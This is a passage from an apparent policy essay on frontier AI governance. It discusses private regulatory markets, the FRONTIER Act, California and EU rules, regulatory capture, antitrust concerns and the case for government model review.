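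OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each would let the other probe its models for weaknesses through an ordinary software connection, and each would promise not to keep the other's data. If one company refused access, the other could go to court, which most voluntary testing promises don't allow. But the agreement would cover only released models, and the two companies could presumably agree to change it at any time. A contract between two AI developers also has no obvious equivalent to the unions that represented the people at risk under the Bangladesh accord and had a role in enforcing it.

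### Regulatory markets

Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed requiring each AI developer to hire a licensed private regulator. The government would set the results that regulation had to achieve, and the regulators, which could be companies or non-profits, would compete to find the best way of achieving them. The government would supervise the regulators rather than inspect every developer.

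Clark and Hadfield illustrate the idea with commercial drones, whose AI systems an attacker might fool with a specially altered image. A government might set a maximum rate of accidents from such attacks. One private regulator could then require laboratory tests before each software update, while another could monitor drones in flight. If the second method proved cheaper and just as safe, the regulator that devised it would win customers without persuading a legislature to change the rules.

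Their plan differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, chooses the goal. They argue that self-regulation lacks political accountability, since voters cannot remove the people who decide how much risk is acceptable. They also doubt that public agencies can keep up with AI on their own, because agencies work slowly and have little money to invent better ways to regulate.

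Like auditors, private regulators might be lenient towards the developers that pay them. The government can prevent this most easily when failures are frequent enough to measure. With drones, for example, it could compare accident rates after a year of flights and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients' drones crashed too often. The worst accidents with frontier AI are too rare for such a comparison, so the government would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as near misses and repeated tests.

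Existing arrangements of this kind have had mixed results. Clark and Hadfield count the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX among the failures. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. Clark and Hadfield find more encouraging lessons in the private certification of medical devices and in the regulation of British lawyers, where approved bodies supervise different branches of the profession.

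### The FRONTIER Act and the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bring a version of this market to the largest American AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, the federal government would license competing verification organisations, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the verification model and campaigns for it. Each organisation would use its own methods to judge whether a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risk.

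A verifier would have to find the company's safety protocols rigorous enough to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. Since the verifier judges a company's protocols, two verifiers could use different tests on the same developer and reach different conclusions. This leaves room for better tests, but it also lets a developer seek out a lenient verifier.

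The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up in practice. Fathom wants the bill to go further and let officials press a company to fix gaps in its safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. This would deal with rare disasters better than revoking a licence after one has happened.

OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

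California has already put verification organisations into state law through SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 along with the auditor registration law AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a way to reward developers for accepting private oversight. Under the original bill, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries their models caused. Legislators amended the bill repeatedly, so the original version is not a reliable guide to the final law.

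The original idea is still of interest because it would have given legal weight to a voluntary standard. A developer that expects certification to save it $50 million in damages will pay $10 million for it without being ordered to. But that $50 million is compensation that injured people would no longer be able to win in court. If the certifier had been lenient, those people would lose both the protection of a proper test and their compensation.

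Illinois's SB 315 became part of a debate over whether states should keep making such laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law based on recent and pending state measures, including SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the federal law would override the states' own rules. In September Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework as a national floor, which states could presumably exceed.

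One national rule would be simpler for developers than a different rule in every state. But if states could not regulate, they could no longer threaten to, and such threats make self-regulation stricter. Losing that pressure would matter less if Congress passed a strong law and a federal agency enforced it than if Congress set a weak standard that states could not improve.

### The European Union's code

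The European Union began with binding duties and then asked outside experts to explain how developers could meet them. Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must conduct adversarial testing, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

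These duties are broad and leave unclear how much testing is enough. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of a more specific Code of Practice, and around a thousand companies, academics and campaigners took part. The experts published the code in July 2025, and the European Commission then approved it as an adequate way for developers to show that they are meeting their duties.

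Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still subject to Article 55. A developer outside the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which could involve more work and more questions.

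Peers can therefore write detailed guidance without the power to decide whether developers have any duty. Developers can use a better method if they have one, but they cannot legally avoid testing just because they object to it. However, the code is not professional self-regulation, because its drafters were outside experts rather than representatives chosen by engineers.

Google and Amazon signed the European code but not the Paris call, which has no sanctions. This is some evidence that legal backing helps, though the companies may have preferred the code's content or wanted easier relations with a regulator in a large market. Signing also shows only that a company has formally adopted the code.

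The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The record up to December 2026 cannot show whether the Commission will use these powers firmly, because four months is a short time to investigate a complex safety failure. Developers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, which further limits the early evidence.

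In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. Fladgate reads this as a sign that the Commission does not want to rely on the AI Act alone. Cooperation might help the Commission learn what companies know about their models, but it could also make the threat of a fine less convincing if developers conclude that the Commission would rather negotiate.

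### Can companies capture their own regulator?

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it regulates at the public's expense. The planned authority would be especially vulnerable to capture, because three developers are designing it and discussing who should lead it. They could choose tests that their models already pass, or define an incident so narrowly that the statistics leave out most of their failures. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution without solving the problem.

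Hassabis proposes a board made up mostly of independent technical experts. This would help only if the developers could not choose or dismiss those experts. Barnes's possible role raises another difficulty, because she runs METR, an evaluator that might want the authority's certification. She could stay out of any decision about METR, but she would still be advising on the rules for its competitors.

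A state mandate may not solve the problem, because government agencies can be captured too. The 737 MAX case shows that a public regulator can come to depend on a manufacturer's expertise. But the public has more ways to correct an agency than to correct a professional body, such as court challenges, legislative hearings and freedom of information requests.

A public body could check a private authority's work by repeating a few of its tests each year, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. It could then publish any large differences.

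### The "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported his complaint and said that OpenAI had confirmed the plan for the body.

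A testing rule can hurt small companies even if nobody intends it to. A review that costs $20 million is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year and 10 per cent for one earning $200 million. A large developer may therefore welcome an expensive rule that protects it from competition. Cohere has a commercial interest in weaker rules for smaller companies, but this does not make Gomez's objection wrong.

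Hassabis's proposal would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, which would remove much of the burden. It would also put representatives of open-source developers on the board. The authority that was reported in September does less to answer the complaint. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are not expected to face its first evaluations, but their models could become subject to its standards later. Until then, these developers would avoid the burden of testing but might have no say in the rules.

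Federal law addresses a similar problem at FINRA by requiring that its rules give members fair representation in choosing its directors and restrict competition no more than the law's purposes require. An AI authority could adopt such conditions voluntarily. It could also charge fees in proportion to revenue, publish draft tests for comment, and give votes to companies that its tests do not yet cover.

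Open models raise a technical problem that votes would not settle. A developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company that sells access to a model on its own computers can fix a flaw after release or withdraw the model. A stricter test before release may therefore be reasonable for open models, even though it would burden their developers more and help their closed competitors. The standard would be fairer if it stated the danger that justifies each difference, so that open developers could challenge the reasoning.

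Cohere has not rejected common standards in principle. The Paris call, which it signed in November, commits signatories to develop and follow common technical standards, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. Cohere may have found the call more acceptable than a plan designed by three larger rivals because several governments were involved.

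### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a shared safety standard is such an agreement. In September Dario Amodei asked for a narrow exemption to let frontier developers coordinate on safety. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Fladgate reports that he also warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from new rivals.

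There are good historical reasons to be wary of giving peer-written standards the force of law. The US National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes an electrical safety code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. To keep out this cheaper product, makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel companies from antitrust law.

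The case does not make shared safety tests illegal. Companies in many industries write technical standards together, and courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition. Three developers would run a fairly small legal risk by publishing a common method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon, especially if others can comment on the method and nobody has to use it.

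An agreement to slow development is much riskier than one on common testing, because competitors would be jointly holding back a product. Hassabis's proposed body could coordinate such a slowdown if it judged one necessary. Amodei's exemption therefore matters more for pacing AI than for testing it. Companies could begin common testing without waiting for Congress to decide on the exemption.

Government supervision can also protect a private regulator from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that brokers could not be sued under antitrust law for fixing their commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise those rates. An AI authority without a federal role would probably lack this protection. But the case supports Ferguson's concern, since customers paid fixed prices under a regulator's supervision. Congress could limit any exemption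 for AI developers to published safety agreements approved by an agency, exclude agreements on prices, and make the exemption expire after a few years.

### Why not let the government review the models?

Some critics think private standards are the wrong starting point. Josh Gottheimer, who backed the employees' letter on pacing AI, wants mandatory rules, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The AI developers also disagree about the government's role. Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), while Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews.

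ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) sets out a detailed version of this approach. A federal regulator would write the minimum safety standards itself, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, so companies would contribute their knowledge without controlling the result. The government could use an emergency power to intervene against an imminent danger that the standards did not cover, and a court would promptly review its decision.

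Hassabis's main answer is that testing needs very good engineers and a great deal of computing power, which industry money could pay for. Legislators could meet much of this objection by charging developers a compulsory fee and letting the agency pay competitive salaries. The agency would still have to find enough qualified people, but so would a private authority, since both would hire from the same small field.

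Political control is a harder problem. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and an agency under a president with that view might test little or approve whatever companies submitted. A private authority could keep working through a change of government. But its founders could weaken it whenever competition made testing inconvenient, as Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and voters would have no say.

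Government testers also need the power to require developers to take part. According to Fladgate, Anthropic decided in September not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release, although most leading developers, including Anthropic, had cooperated with such testing for about two years. The institute had the expertise and experience that critics often say governments lack, but it could not compel the company to cooperate. The decision increased pressure on the British government to give the institute a basis in law.

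ARI would guard against political weakening by forbidding the regulator to lower its standards below a level it had already set. This would make it harder for a future administration to abandon testing quietly. But researchers will probably discover that some of today's tests measure the wrong thing, and a rule against weaker standards could keep those tests in place. The regulator would need to be able to replace a bad test with a better one for the same danger, and outside experts would be well placed to judge whether the new test was better.
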